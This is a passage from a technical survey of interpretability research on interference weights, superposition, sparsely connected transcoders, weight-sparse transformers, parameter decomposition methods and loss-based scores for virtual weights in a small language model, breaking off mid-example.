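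The pattern of interference weights also depends on how rarely the features are active. In another set of fully trained networks, when each feature was active on a quarter of inputs, the weights took only the few distinct values that a pentagon arrangement gives. When each feature was active on one input in a thousand, the weights showed no clean geometry, but no interference weight exceeded a certain ceiling. A negative bias might explain the ceiling, since it cancels the effect of any positive overlap smaller than the bias's magnitude when only one feature is active.

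### When real weights are small

Copying is an easy case for anyone who wants to sort the weights, because every ideal weight is either 1 or 0. The histogram for base64 had shown that useful weights in a language model can be small enough to mix with the rest. Olah and colleagues therefore replaced the identity with a more varied circuit,

$$y = \text{ReLU}(A x + v) ,$$

and trained a network with separate matrices for entering and leaving the bottleneck:

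$$h = W_{\text{down}}\, x, \qquad y' = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{up}}\, h + b) .$$

The virtual weights are now $U = W_{\text{up}} W_{\text{down}}$, and the correct answer is $A$.

The network had 128 features and 16 dimensions. The features formed eight groups of 16, and only connections within a group could be nonzero. Olah and colleagues set most of those to zero and drew the rest at random between 0 and 1. They give the share of nonzero connections within a group as 0.5 in one place and 0.1 for the network they plotted. At 0.1, about 205 of the 16,384 entries of $A$ are nonzero. Every entry of $v$ was $-0.1$.

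Olah and colleagues found the overlap they were looking for in this network's weight histogram. Some overlap follows from the choice of $A$, since a fifth of its nonzero entries are below 0.2. Suppose that the 16,179 unwanted weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the network learns the wanted ones exactly. A cutoff at 0.4 would keep about 123 wanted weights and 370 unwanted ones. Raising it to 0.7 would leave only about four unwanted weights but discard 70% of the wanted ones. The weights the network actually learned are even harder to separate, because Olah and colleagues also saw shrinkage, meaning that the wanted weights came out smaller than their ideal values.

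It was difficult to find a circuit that behaved this way. With many choices of $A$, two seeds ended in the same arrangement, or in two arrangements where the weights kept in one were dropped in the other, and the scatter plot became uninformative. The group structure helped, but the intended behaviour still didn't last until training converged. Each feature was also active on 30% of inputs, much more often than in a language model, so about 38 were active at once in 16 dimensions.

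### Cheaper ways to sort the weights

Neither definition is practical to apply to every weight in a large model. The first requires storing and training a matrix with an entry for every pair of features, and measuring $\Delta L$ requires testing the loss once for each pair. Olah and colleagues were training cross-layer transcoders with tens of millions of features and worried that they might eventually need billions.

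On the second toy model, they compared four scores that take less compute than $\Delta L$. The simplest was the virtual weight itself. Expected attribution (ERA) and its target-weighted form (TWERA) multiply the weight by coactivation statistics. The fourth, frequency, measured how often the two features were active together and ignored the weight. For comparison, they also ranked the weights by $\Delta L$. They counted a weight as real if its $\Delta L$ was above 0.0001.

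To evaluate a ranking, Olah and colleagues took its top weights and measured precision, the share of those weights that are real, and recall, the share of all real weights that are among them. Recall counts every real weight equally, but losing a crucial connection is much worse than losing a marginal one, so they replaced it with "loss gain", the sum of $\Delta L$ over the selected weights. If three real weights have a $\Delta L$ of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.001, a method that finds only the first has a recall of 33% but captures 98% of the possible gain. They found the results much more promising on this measure, so a heuristic can miss many real weights and still find the ones that matter most.

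The comparison uses $\Delta L$ both to define which weights are real and to set how much each one counts, so it can't detect cases where removing a single weight is misleading, as in the table of cancelling weights above.

### Learning the ranking

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) raised this objection and tested a different approach on a copy of the second toy model. Their method gives every weight a score and learns the scores by gradient descent. Each step draws a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-scoring weights, suppresses the others, and adjusts the scores to lower the loss. Because $k$ keeps changing, the method produces a single ranking in which smaller selections nest inside larger ones, like matryoshka dolls.

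Arora and colleagues froze $W_{\text{down}}$ while training the copy because this reliably reproduced the original behaviour. The network could learn how to read features from the bottleneck but not how to arrange them in it, so it may have had interference that a fully trained network would avoid.

They compared their method with the four heuristics and with Expected Gradients, which estimates each weight's importance from the slope of the loss at random points between the full network and one with the weights removed. Both methods did far better than the heuristics on Olah and colleagues' own measures. On precision against loss gain, both came close to a ranking by $\Delta L$ itself. A "stepless" version of integrated gradients, apparently another name for Expected Gradients, was best at recovering the nonzero entries of $A$.

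Arora and colleagues then measured the loss with all but the top $k$ weights set to zero at once, a test that accounts for interactions between the removed weights. Matryoshka Attribution with the Adam optimiser gave the cleanest results. It ordered even the interference weights by how harmful they were, which the other methods had trouble doing. Removing the most harmful ones brought the loss below that of the full network. This is possible because deleting entries of $U$ can raise its rank above 16, so the edited matrix can be closer to $A$ than any matrix that fits through the bottleneck.

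Some of this advantage is unsurprising, since Matryoshka Attribution trains on the same kind of loss that the final test measures. It also needs a score for every weight, which means 16,384 scores here but up to $10^{18}$ for a transcoder with a billion features. Because $A$ has no negative entries, neither group's experiments can show how well any method finds useful inhibition, which is where ERA and TWERA are weakest.

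### One stored weight, several connections

Compressed sensing may not be able to recover the ideal weights from the observed ones. The technique reconstructs a long list of mostly zero numbers from a shorter list of measurements, but it requires each measurement to be a weighted sum of the original numbers. Olah and colleagues doubt that stored weights meet this condition because, in the doubling example, two opposite features share one dimension and the sum is twice the weight they need.

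With three features spaced 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, adding up the contributions triples every vector instead of doubling it. The sum is then too large by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2, so no single correction factor works for a network that contains both arrangements. Olah and colleagues don't develop their alternative, taking the largest contribution, into a method for recovering the ideal weights.

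A single shared weight can produce both connections that the task requires and connections that it doesn't, which is a problem for methods of decomposing parameters that would treat the shared weight itself as the meaningful unit, as some would. In the doubling example, one stored number produces two virtual weights of 2, which the task requires, and two of $-2$, which it doesn't. In less symmetrical arrangements, connections only partly share their weights and require different values. Olah and colleagues describe their second toy model as such a case.

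### Features that avoid each other, and features that occur together

The features in both main experiments occurred independently, unlike those in real text. For an appendix, Olah and colleagues trained a network on two sets of 100 features, where every input activated two random features from one set and none from the other. The weights between features in different sets varied more than those between features in the same set, and included very large negative values.

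*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of how language models represent features, distinguishes two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, one feature is present and the network must not output the other. In simultaneous interference, both are present and the network must output each at the right strength. Toy models tend to have little simultaneous interference but a lot of alternating interference. Features from different sets can only interfere in the alternating way. A large negative weight then pushes an absent feature below zero, and the ReLU removes the error. Language has many features that exclude each other, such as different word sequences ending at the same place, so some of the largest negative virtual weights may have no effect.

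Features that often occur together cause a different problem, because interference between them can be useful. In the simplest case, two features always have the same value $f$ and share one dimension, where each has a direction of length $1/\sqrt{2}$. All four virtual weights are then $\tfrac{1}{2}$, and each output is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} f + \tfrac{1}{2} f = f ,$$

which is exactly right. By the first definition, every one of these weights is off by a half. By the second, all four are real, because removing any of them halves an output.

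Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found such constructive interference with word statistics from real text. They used the same kind of copying network, but its inputs recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. The network placed "Christmas" near the months it occurs with, so the presence of "December" helped the network reproduce "Christmas". When all the months were present, their contributions almost cancelled, which prevented the network from outputting "Christmas" when it was absent from the passage.

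Words related to the Beatles relied on this even more. The network could barely reproduce "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. In 81% of the held-out passages containing it, the surrounding words improved the result. In similar passages that lacked the word, a negative bias and the ReLU kept "Beatles" off, so useful and harmful interference affected the same feature.

The effect was stronger with fewer dimensions, and with weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. If a network gives $n$ features separate directions of length 1, its squared weights add up to $n$. If it instead uses the correlations to project the features onto $d$ dimensions, its squared weights add up to only $d$. Language-model training often includes weight decay, so similar arrangements could arise there.

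Prieto and colleagues describe their network as intentionally simple, and they don't have a complete theory of when each kind of interference dominates. They also compared outputs with and without context instead of removing single weights. Still, the weight from "December" to "Christmas" makes sense to a reader and apparently helps the network, although a perfect copying circuit would not contain it. The second definition is more useful for features like these.

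### Whether interference matters for safety

Olah and colleagues argue that researchers can probably ignore interference weights when they study alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. They describe these weights as essentially noise. Training did not favour the weights for their effects, so studying them is unlikely to reveal what aims a model has learned. If this is right, describing only the real weights could be enough for studying alignment, and that description might be short enough to read.

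They are not fully convinced of the claim and say it needs serious scrutiny, but they think it is at least roughly true. They also suspect that the feasibility of global analysis may depend on it.

The argument needs a reliable way to tell the two kinds of weight apart, but $\Delta L$ is an average over the data and can miss weights that matter only on rare inputs. A weight that lowers the loss by 5 on one input in a million has an average effect of 0.000005, far below the threshold of 0.0001, so a filter would discard it as interference. Those rare inputs may be the ones a safety researcher most wants to understand. Interference weights also remain in the running model, and an attacker could use them even if training never did.

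Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a model fail. A simple calculation makes this plausible. If 100 features of length 1 are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the squares of the virtual weights into any one output add up to 5, and only 1 of that comes from the output's own feature. An attacker who changes all the features slightly, in proportion to these weights, can move the output's pre-activation by $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ times the length of the change, compared with 1 times without interference.

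Later evidence also comes from toy models. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) reports that Gorton and Lewis (2025) traced adversarial examples to superposition and found that training a network on attacked inputs reduces superposition. To explain the reduction, Elimadi trained copying networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, some on ordinary inputs and some on a mixture of ordinary and attacked ones. The networks trained on the mixture represented fewer features, but Elimadi had picked the range of sparsity levels in which this happened consistently.

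In another test, Elimadi made 30 features strong and 70 weak. Training on attacked inputs removed exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, even at the two where ordinary training kept all 100 features. The set-up makes this outcome likely, because each attack had a length of roughly 0.9 or more (a tenth of the average input's length), while a weak feature could never exceed 0.2. An attack could erase or imitate a weak feature completely, whether or not that feature overlapped with others. Elimadi didn't remove individual interference weights and attack the network again, which would test more directly whether those weights make it vulnerable.

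## 2025 to 2026: training for sparse connections, and decomposing the parameters instead

Scores such as ERA and $\Delta L$ sort the connections of a trained network. Researchers have also tried training both the dictionary of features and the language model itself to have fewer connections, which would leave less to sort. Others start from the weight matrices instead of features, and split the matrices into parts that each do a small share of the computation.

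### Transcoders with few connections

Olah and colleagues suggested learning which virtual weights to keep, with a small penalty for each one. Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders do this while they learn their features, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes them as targeting interference directly. Each virtual weight $V_{st}$ has a mask $M_{st}$ that is either 0 or 1. In simplified form, the activation of a target feature is

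$$a_t = \sigma\Big( b_t + \sum_s M_{st}\, V_{st}\, a_s \Big) ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the transcoder's activation function. The masks do not depend on the input, so two features are connected either in every text or in none.

Gradient descent cannot adjust a mask that jumps between 0 and 1. Training therefore stores an ordinary number for each connection, uses a smooth curve to convert it to a value between 0 and 1, and sets the mask to 1 if that value is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. The transcoder computes with the mask, while the gradients use the smooth value. A penalty pushes the masks towards 0.

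Each training step runs the dictionary twice. In one pass, the features take the original model's activations as input, as usual. In the other, each feature receives input only from the earlier features that its masks allow. The loss penalizes reconstruction error in both passes and any deviation of the masked pass from the ordinary one.

In an early test on Pythia-70M, an open model with six layers, the reconstruction error fell as the number of connections rose, but it stayed high. Even with every mask set to 1, the masked pass did worse than ordinary dictionaries, because each layer takes the slightly wrong output of earlier layers as input, and the errors build up. Many features never became active, as was also the case with the ordinary dictionaries.

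In a run with a median of about 100 connections per feature, many features and connections looked sensible, but 100 connections are still a lot to read, and a feature for capitalised words after "of" had 169. The test also did not compare these connections with the largest virtual weights of ordinary dictionaries, which might have looked just as sensible.

Some of the computation remained dense. The token embeddings still contributed directly to every feature, and the attention patterns came from the original model.

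The masks also take up too much memory for large dictionaries, since 10 million features form about 50 trillion pairs. Keeping masks for only 1,000 candidate sources per feature would reduce the number of pairs to 10 billion. But if we choose the candidates by coactivation, we may exclude sources that always silence their target, a weakness ERA and TWERA share.

Jacobian sparse autoencoders, which Farnik, Lawson and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply a softer pressure. One autoencoder represents an MLP's input and another its output. On each token, training computes the derivatives of the output features with respect to the input features and penalises the sum of their absolute values. (The matrix of these derivatives is the Jacobian.)

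This penalty weakens most connections without setting them exactly to zero, and a hundred derivatives of 0.01 can together matter as much as one derivative of 1. It also lets an output feature depend on different input features in different texts, whereas the masks fix one list of input features for all texts. A global circuit needs a fixed list, but the model may not have a short one.

A sparse substitute can also reproduce the original's activations while computing them differently. Suppose features A and B are always active together at strength 1, and each adds 1 to the same target. Training could mask B's connection and double A's without changing the target's activation. A reader of the substitute would then conclude that B has no influence on the target, and that suppressing A would remove the target's whole input, when in the original it would remove only half.

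Cross-layer transcoders can misrepresent a model even without masks. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model that uses a known circuit to compute logical functions. The transcoders could rewrite a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits with the same behaviour. A penalty on connections might encourage such shortcuts, since one direct connection incurs a smaller penalty than a chain of three.

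### Models with few nonzero weights

If the model itself has few connections, we don't need a substitute. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code, leaving as few as one weight in a thousand nonzero. After each training update, they kept only the largest entries of every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and, over roughly the first half of training, reduced the number of entries they kept.

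Rotating the residual stream is harmless in an ordinary transformer, but here it would make most of these zeros nonzero. The stream's coordinates, which Gao and colleagues call channels, can therefore have meanings of their own.

Most virtual weights between neurons should then be exactly zero. Suppose each neuron writes to 4 of 2,048 channels, chosen at random, and each later neuron reads from 4. The chance that the two share a channel is about $16/2048$, or 0.8%, so more than 99% of the virtual weights would be zero. The channels in a real model are not random, but the estimate shows how much sparser these connections are than in a dense model, where nearly every pair of neurons has some connection.

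*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post by one of the researchers behind the method, claims that weight sparsity is a straightforward way to ensure there are no interference weights. This seems too strong, because although a connection of zero can't interfere, the remaining connections might still do more harm than good. Gao and colleagues found that concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models.

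To measure how readable the models were, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of at most 0.15. Its nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the places where a layer reads or writes one residual channel, and its edges are the nonzero weights between them. They froze every node outside the circuit at its average activation over the training data, which is called mean ablation. At the same training loss, circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense one.

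The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the output of the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the output of the second, which determines the closing mark. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model. This circuit uses 9 of them, but a reader without a task in mind would have to consider them all.

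Other circuits are harder to find from the weights alone. A model determines whether to close a nested list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. The main circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and smaller contributors that Gao and colleagues left out have another 1,217.

They could still use this circuit to predict a mistake. Because the signal is an average, it weakens as a list gets longer, so the model should close long nested lists wrongly. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence than the circuit's size because it concerned inputs outside the original task.

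Sparsity makes the model less capable. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero gave smaller circuits but a higher training loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits smaller and lowered the loss. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. They doubt that sparse models will ever compete with the most capable models.

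The model also has one dense part, a table with a trainable number for every pair of current and next tokens. With this table, the sparse weights don't have to represent how often one token follows another. The table's entries avoid weight superposition because they bypass the residual stream, but the number of entries is the square of the vocabulary size.

The main dispute is whether the circuits describe what the model does. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results and presented evidence that the circuits can differ from the model's true computation.

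For example, suppose two nodes affect the choice of quotation mark. One adds 2 to the logit of the right mark relative to the wrong one, and the other subtracts 1. Both effects average zero over the training data, so mean ablation removes them.

| Nodes left in place | Lead of the right mark | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| both (the full model) | 1 | 0.31 |
| the supporting node | 2 | 0.13 |
| the opposing node | −1 | 1.31 |

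A search for the smallest circuit with a loss below 0.15 would keep only the supporting node. That circuit appears sufficient because it meets the target, and necessary because deleting it ruins the prediction. But it is more confident in the right answer than the full model, which also uses a node that lowers that answer's probability. If the opposing node matters in other texts, the circuit omits that too.

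Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test. They say full confidence in a circuit would require a form of causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* takes Drori's result as a warning against judging a method only by how small its circuits are at a given loss.

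A different test examines single weights instead of whole circuits. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes Weightpedia, a project that sets randomly chosen nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models to zero, one at a time, and records which predictions change. The aim is to write a short program that correctly predicts when a weight matters. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), from the same project, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained, unlike weights in dense models. A weight can have a clear effect and still make predictions worse.

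To apply their method to existing models, Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models together with a dense one, using "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. In one test, they changed a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, then used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a string with a single quotation mark when it had opened with a double one. A similar experiment on line endings in code had a weaker effect. The results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but the dense model could still compute it differently.

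### Splitting the parameters into components

Parameter decomposition splits the weights of an ordinary trained model into components. In attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), introduced in 2025, each component is a vector with one number for every parameter of the model. The components must add up to the original parameters, and only a few should be necessary for any one input. Each should also be simple, in practice meaning that its matrices have low rank. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that APD recovered the known mechanisms of toy models, including some with features in superposition.

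Since every APD component is as large as the whole model, the method is too expensive for most language models. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), also from 2025, uses smaller pieces called subcomponents. Each belongs to a single weight matrix $W$ and has rank one:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^{T} .$$

A subcomponent reads the direction $v_c$ and writes the direction $u_c$. This looks like the singular value decomposition that Merullo and colleagues applied to attention heads, but there can be more subcomponents than the rank of the matrix, and their directions can overlap. The sum can therefore represent mechanisms in superposition. A mechanism that needs several ranks or several matrices is a group of subcomponents, and SPD left finding these groups to later work.

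Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this to a language model with a method they call VPD, or adversarial parameter decomposition. A second network estimates the causal importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent at each token, from 0 for unnecessary to 1 for fully necessary. The method then replaces each matrix by

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c\, v_c^{T}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1 .$$

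The model's output should stay nearly the same for any values of the masks $m_c$ in this range. An unnecessary subcomponent can therefore be absent, partly present or fully present.

If two subcomponents cancel each other, like the opposite weights in the July 2025 example, removing only one would change the output, so VPD has to count both as important.

The rule also discourages feature splitting, in which a dictionary replaces one general feature with many narrow ones. If VPD used a separate subcomponent for every context, the ones marked unnecessary could still be switched on, and their combined output would be too large.

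No one can test every combination of masks, so during training Bushnaq and colleagues sampled some at random and used gradients to search for others that would damage the output most. They also penalised the number of important subcomponents, with a heavier penalty for those that were important on many tokens.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with about 67 million parameters and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. VPD split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use. On average, 205 had an importance above zero at each token. When they trained decompositions with half to four times as many subcomponents available, the number that became active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, by contrast, used more features as their dictionaries grew.

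With all subcomponents active, the loss was 2.72 nats, against 2.71 for the original model. With only the important ones active, it rose to 2.94. The original model had reached that loss after about 12% of its training computation, so the gap is larger than it looks. VPD still had a lower loss than transcoders with the same number of active units when each method used its standard training objective. That lead disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained and tested the methods on a range of matched objectives, though the transcoders did poorly on objectives they had not been trained on.

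The decomposition only partly meets the demand that every combination should work. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the KL divergence from the original output (a measure of how far the probabilities have moved) was 0.83 nats. It rose to 3.8 nats after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable, but the result means that some subcomponents marked as unnecessary can have a drastic effect in certain combinations.

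### Directions in the loss landscape

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, define components as directions in parameter space. For each input, they measure the difference between the model's output and its output on another, randomly chosen input. They then compute the gradient of this difference with respect to all the parameters, which shows how a small change to each parameter would move the first output towards or away from the second. A few components should be enough to reconstruct the gradient for any input. Unlike APD's components, these do not have to add up to the model's weights.

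When an input feature is inactive, changing a weight that reads from it doesn't change the output, so the gradient for that weight is zero. Gradients from many inputs can therefore show which parameters work together, even when several circuits share the same parameter, which Chrisman and colleagues call circuit superposition.

They tested it with a toy network that should compute $y = Ax$ for ten input features, using a hidden layer of only five dimensions. They drew the entries of $A$ at random between 0 and 3. Each output should depend on all ten inputs, so the weights from the hidden layer to an output have to serve ten circuits. The method found ten components, each corresponding to one input feature, and reconstructed the gradients with an error of 6.4%. Apart from an arbitrary scale, the products of the weights within each component matched the entries of $A$ with an $r^2$ of 0.92.

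The errors were larger in other networks. In a network that squares its inputs, the error was 32%, partly because the settings allowed less than one component per input on average. In one attention block of a small model trained on children's stories, the error was 40% with 100 components. Many of these components still seemed interpretable, such as one that was active where "Thank" should be followed by "you". The method also assumes that the effects of small parameter changes predict the effects of large ones. Chrisman and colleagues found this surprisingly reliable in their toy models but do not expect it to hold for every circuit.

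### Interference between parameter components

Shi and colleagues point out that APD and its successors have not been tested on a network where the interference in each connection is known exactly. Olah and colleagues' second toy model would allow such a test, because its ideal matrix is known. Chrisman and colleagues' network comes close, because a matrix of rank 5 cannot match $A$ exactly, so some interference is unavoidable. To show that the decomposition removes this interference, we would also need to know how closely the network's raw virtual weights match $A$. Shi and colleagues add that APD assumes mechanisms combine linearly in the weights, which Olah and colleagues doubt.

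Even a perfect decomposition would leave virtual weights to sort. If one subcomponent writes $u_c$ to the residual stream and a later one reads $v_{c'}$ from it, their virtual weight is

$$v_{c'} \cdot u_c .$$

This is the same product as for transcoder features, with the same bottleneck. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* therefore predicts similar interference between the components of APD and VPD, but does not measure it. Bushnaq and colleagues also expect superposition to cause interactions between activations and subcomponents that don't matter for the output, which is partly why they track causal importance separately from activation.

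When there are few subcomponents, the weights between them can still be informative. Bushnaq and colleagues calculated a fixed interaction strength for each pair of query and key subcomponents in an attention layer, at each distance between tokens. They needed one statistic from data, the usual sign of each subcomponent's activation, to tell whether a pair raises or lowers attention. The model's second layer used only 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs. One pair stood out with strong positive values at short distances in several heads. Removing its query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing others had little effect.

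Connections through the residual stream are far more numerous. VPD can switch off a subcomponent on tokens where it is unnecessary, which removes the interference it would have caused there. But when two subcomponents are necessary on the same token, an accidental virtual weight between them stays active, and one cannot tell from their importance scores whether that connection helps the model.

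## 2026: scoring the virtual weights of a small language model

We can test whether a connection helps a model by removing it and measuring how the loss changes. Olah and colleagues did this in their toy models in July 2025. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson did it for a transformer trained on real text, and added a score that takes less compute, which they could calculate for every virtual weight in the model. The citation gives only the year, 2026, but the paper most likely appeared in August. It was missing from a 28 July copy of RSS Parrot's automatic relay of posts from *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the site that published it, and the site's own index listed it by 21 August.

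### The model and its transcoder

The most accurate measurements take too much computation to run on a large model, so Turner and colleagues trained a very small one, with a single layer, 256 dimensions, four attention heads and no normalisation. About 2.1 million of its 2.9 million parameters are in the embedding and unembedding matrices. They trained it on about 98 million tokens in a single pass and kept its position vectors, one for each of the 1,024 positions in a text, fixed throughout.

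Turner and colleagues trained the transcoder, which has 4,096 features, on about 1.6 billion activation vectors from the model.

A strong virtual weight between two learned features that seem unrelated may be interference, or the transcoder may have mixed several meanings into one of the features. Tokens and logits avoid this ambiguity because we already know what each of them stands for. If a token strongly promotes another token that never follows it, the transcoder can't be the cause, because it plays no part in that connection.

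Because the model has only one layer, Turner and colleagues needed learned features only for its MLP. They did not split the attention heads into features, although they think all four are probably polysemantic, as are several of the transcoder's features.

### Six families of virtual weights

The expanded model has four kinds of unit: tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits. Its input at each place in the text is a list of 5,120 numbers, one for each of the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions. Exactly two of them are 1, and the rest are 0. Let $W_{EP}$ be the matrix whose columns are the embeddings of all the tokens and positions. Every virtual weight then belongs to one of six families:

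| Family | Matrix product | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | $W_U W_{EP}$ | 21.0 million |
| Tokens→Features | $W_{\text{enc}} W_{EP}$ | 21.0 million |
| Features→Logits | $W_U W_{\text{dec}}$ | 16.8 million |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | $W_U W_O W_V W_{EP}$ | 83.9 million |
| Tokens→OV→Features | $W_{\text{enc}} W_O W_V W_{EP}$ | 83.9 million |
| QK | $W_{EP}^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K W_{EP}$ | 104.9 million |

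"Tokens" in these names includes positions. The last three families have a separate matrix for each of the four heads, which is why they are so large. The total is 331,350,016.

The families work together when, for example, the model has read " Ralph" earlier in the text and now has to predict "alph" after "R". The Tokens→Logits weight from "R" to "alph" adds the same amount to the "alph" logit after every "R". The QK weight between "R" and " Ralph" affects how much a head attends to the earlier name, and the Tokens→OV→Logits weight from " Ralph" to "alph" determines how much the head then adds to the logit. "R" can also activate transcoder features directly, and " Ralph" can activate them through attention. Those features change the logits through their own weights.

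In full, the logits at position $q$ are

$$z = W_U W_{EP}\, t_q + \sum_h W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_{EP}\, m^h + W_U W_{\text{dec}}\, f + W_U (b_{\text{dec}} + e) .$$

Here $t_q$ is the input list at that position and $f$ contains the feature activations. The list $m^h$ records the share of head $h$'s attention that goes to each token and each position. If " Ralph" occurs twice and the two occurrences receive 30% and 20% of the head's attention, the entry for " Ralph" is 0.5.

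The vector $e$ is the difference between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's. Adding it makes the expanded model's output exactly match the original's. But $e$ varies from input to input, and no virtual weight accounts for it, so Turner and colleagues add it as a correction at every token and leave it out of the scores. The scores therefore cover only the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder reproduces. The scores for weights into features also measure how the transcoder responds when a weight is removed, and the real MLP might respond differently.

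Expanding the model's 2.9 million parameters into 331 million virtual weights adds no information. The expansion gives each of a token's connections its own number, where the original model computes them all from the same 256 numbers in the token's embedding. But the original bottlenecks still limit the rank of the expanded matrices, to at most 256 for the Tokens→Logits matrix and at most 64 for each head's matrices.

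### Effectiveness: how far a weight moves the output

The first score, effectiveness, estimates how much the output probabilities change when we remove a weight. On a given token, let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$ in the full model, and let $a_i$ be the amount the weight adds to logit $i$. Without the weight, the probabilities would be

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{-a_i}}{\sum_k p_k\, e^{-a_k}} .$$

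The KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities is the average of $\ln(p_i / p'_i)$, weighted by $p_i$. Substituting the formula for $p'_i$ gives

$$\sum_i p_i a_i + \ln \sum_i p_i\, e^{-a_i} .$$

The first term is the mean of $a$ under the model's probabilities. For small $a$, the second term is approximately minus that mean plus half the variance. The means cancel, which leaves

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \text{Var}_p(a) .$$

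*Jacobian Scopes* (2026), a study of how input tokens influence predictions, gives the general reason why no first-order term remains. The divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its slope there is zero. Only differences between logits matter, and the variance accounts for this because it is zero when a weight adds the same amount to every logit.

Effectiveness is the average of this quantity over all tokens in the data. Turner and colleagues call it Fisher effectiveness because the variance equals $a^{T} F a$, where $F = \text{diag}(p) - p p^{T}$ is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax.

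For a weight $w$ that leads to a single logit $j$, the formula becomes simpler. The weight adds $s w$ to that logit, where $s$ is the source's activation, and nothing to the others. For a token, $s$ is 1 or 0. For a weight through an attention head, it is the head's total attention to the source token. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean:

$$s^2 w^2 p_j - (s w p_j)^2 = s^2 w^2\, p_j (1 - p_j) .$$

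Averaging over the data gives

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[ s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j) \big] .$$

The factor $p_j(1 - p_j)$ is at most 0.25, and it is close to zero when the model is almost certain that token $j$ will or won't come next. A large weight to a token that the other paths have already made very unlikely therefore has little effect. ERA and TWERA, the earlier scores based on coactivation, rely on the assumption that a large effect inside the model also reaches its output.

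Effectiveness also does not depend on the arbitrary scale of transcoder features. It is measured in nats for every family of weights, so we can compare a weight into a feature with a weight into a logit.

The idea goes back to Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon, classical methods for shrinking networks that rank parameters by the curvature of the loss. At a minimum, that curvature agrees on average with the Fisher information. Unlike the parameters those methods remove, virtual weights cannot vary independently.

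### Helpfulness: whether the change is an improvement

Effectiveness has no sign, since it contains $w^2$. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when we remove the weight, which Olah and colleagues called $\Delta L$. For a weight into a logit, we can calculate helpfulness exactly without running the model again.

Let $c$ be the token that actually comes next. The loss is $\ln Z - z_c$, where $Z = \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Removing $s w$ from logit $j$ multiplies one term of $Z$ by $e^{-sw}$. The ratio of the new sum to the old one is

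$$r = 1 - p_j \left( 1 - e^{-sw} \right) .$$

If the next token is not $j$, the loss changes by $\ln r$. If it is $j$, its own logit has also fallen, so the loss changes by $\ln r + s w$. Averaging over the data gives

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \ln\!\big( 1 - p_j (1 - e^{-sw}) \big) + s w\, \mathbf{1}(c = j) \Big] .$$

If a target never occurs, only the logarithm remains, so a positive weight to it can only be harmful and a negative weight can only be helpful.

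### Two weights compared

Suppose two weights have sources that are each active on one token in a thousand, with $s = 1$. The larger weight, $w = 2$, leads to a token that never occurs and that the model gives a probability of one in a million. The smaller weight, $w = 0.5$, leads to a token that the model predicts with 20% probability and that comes next 20% of the time.

For the larger weight, the effectiveness is

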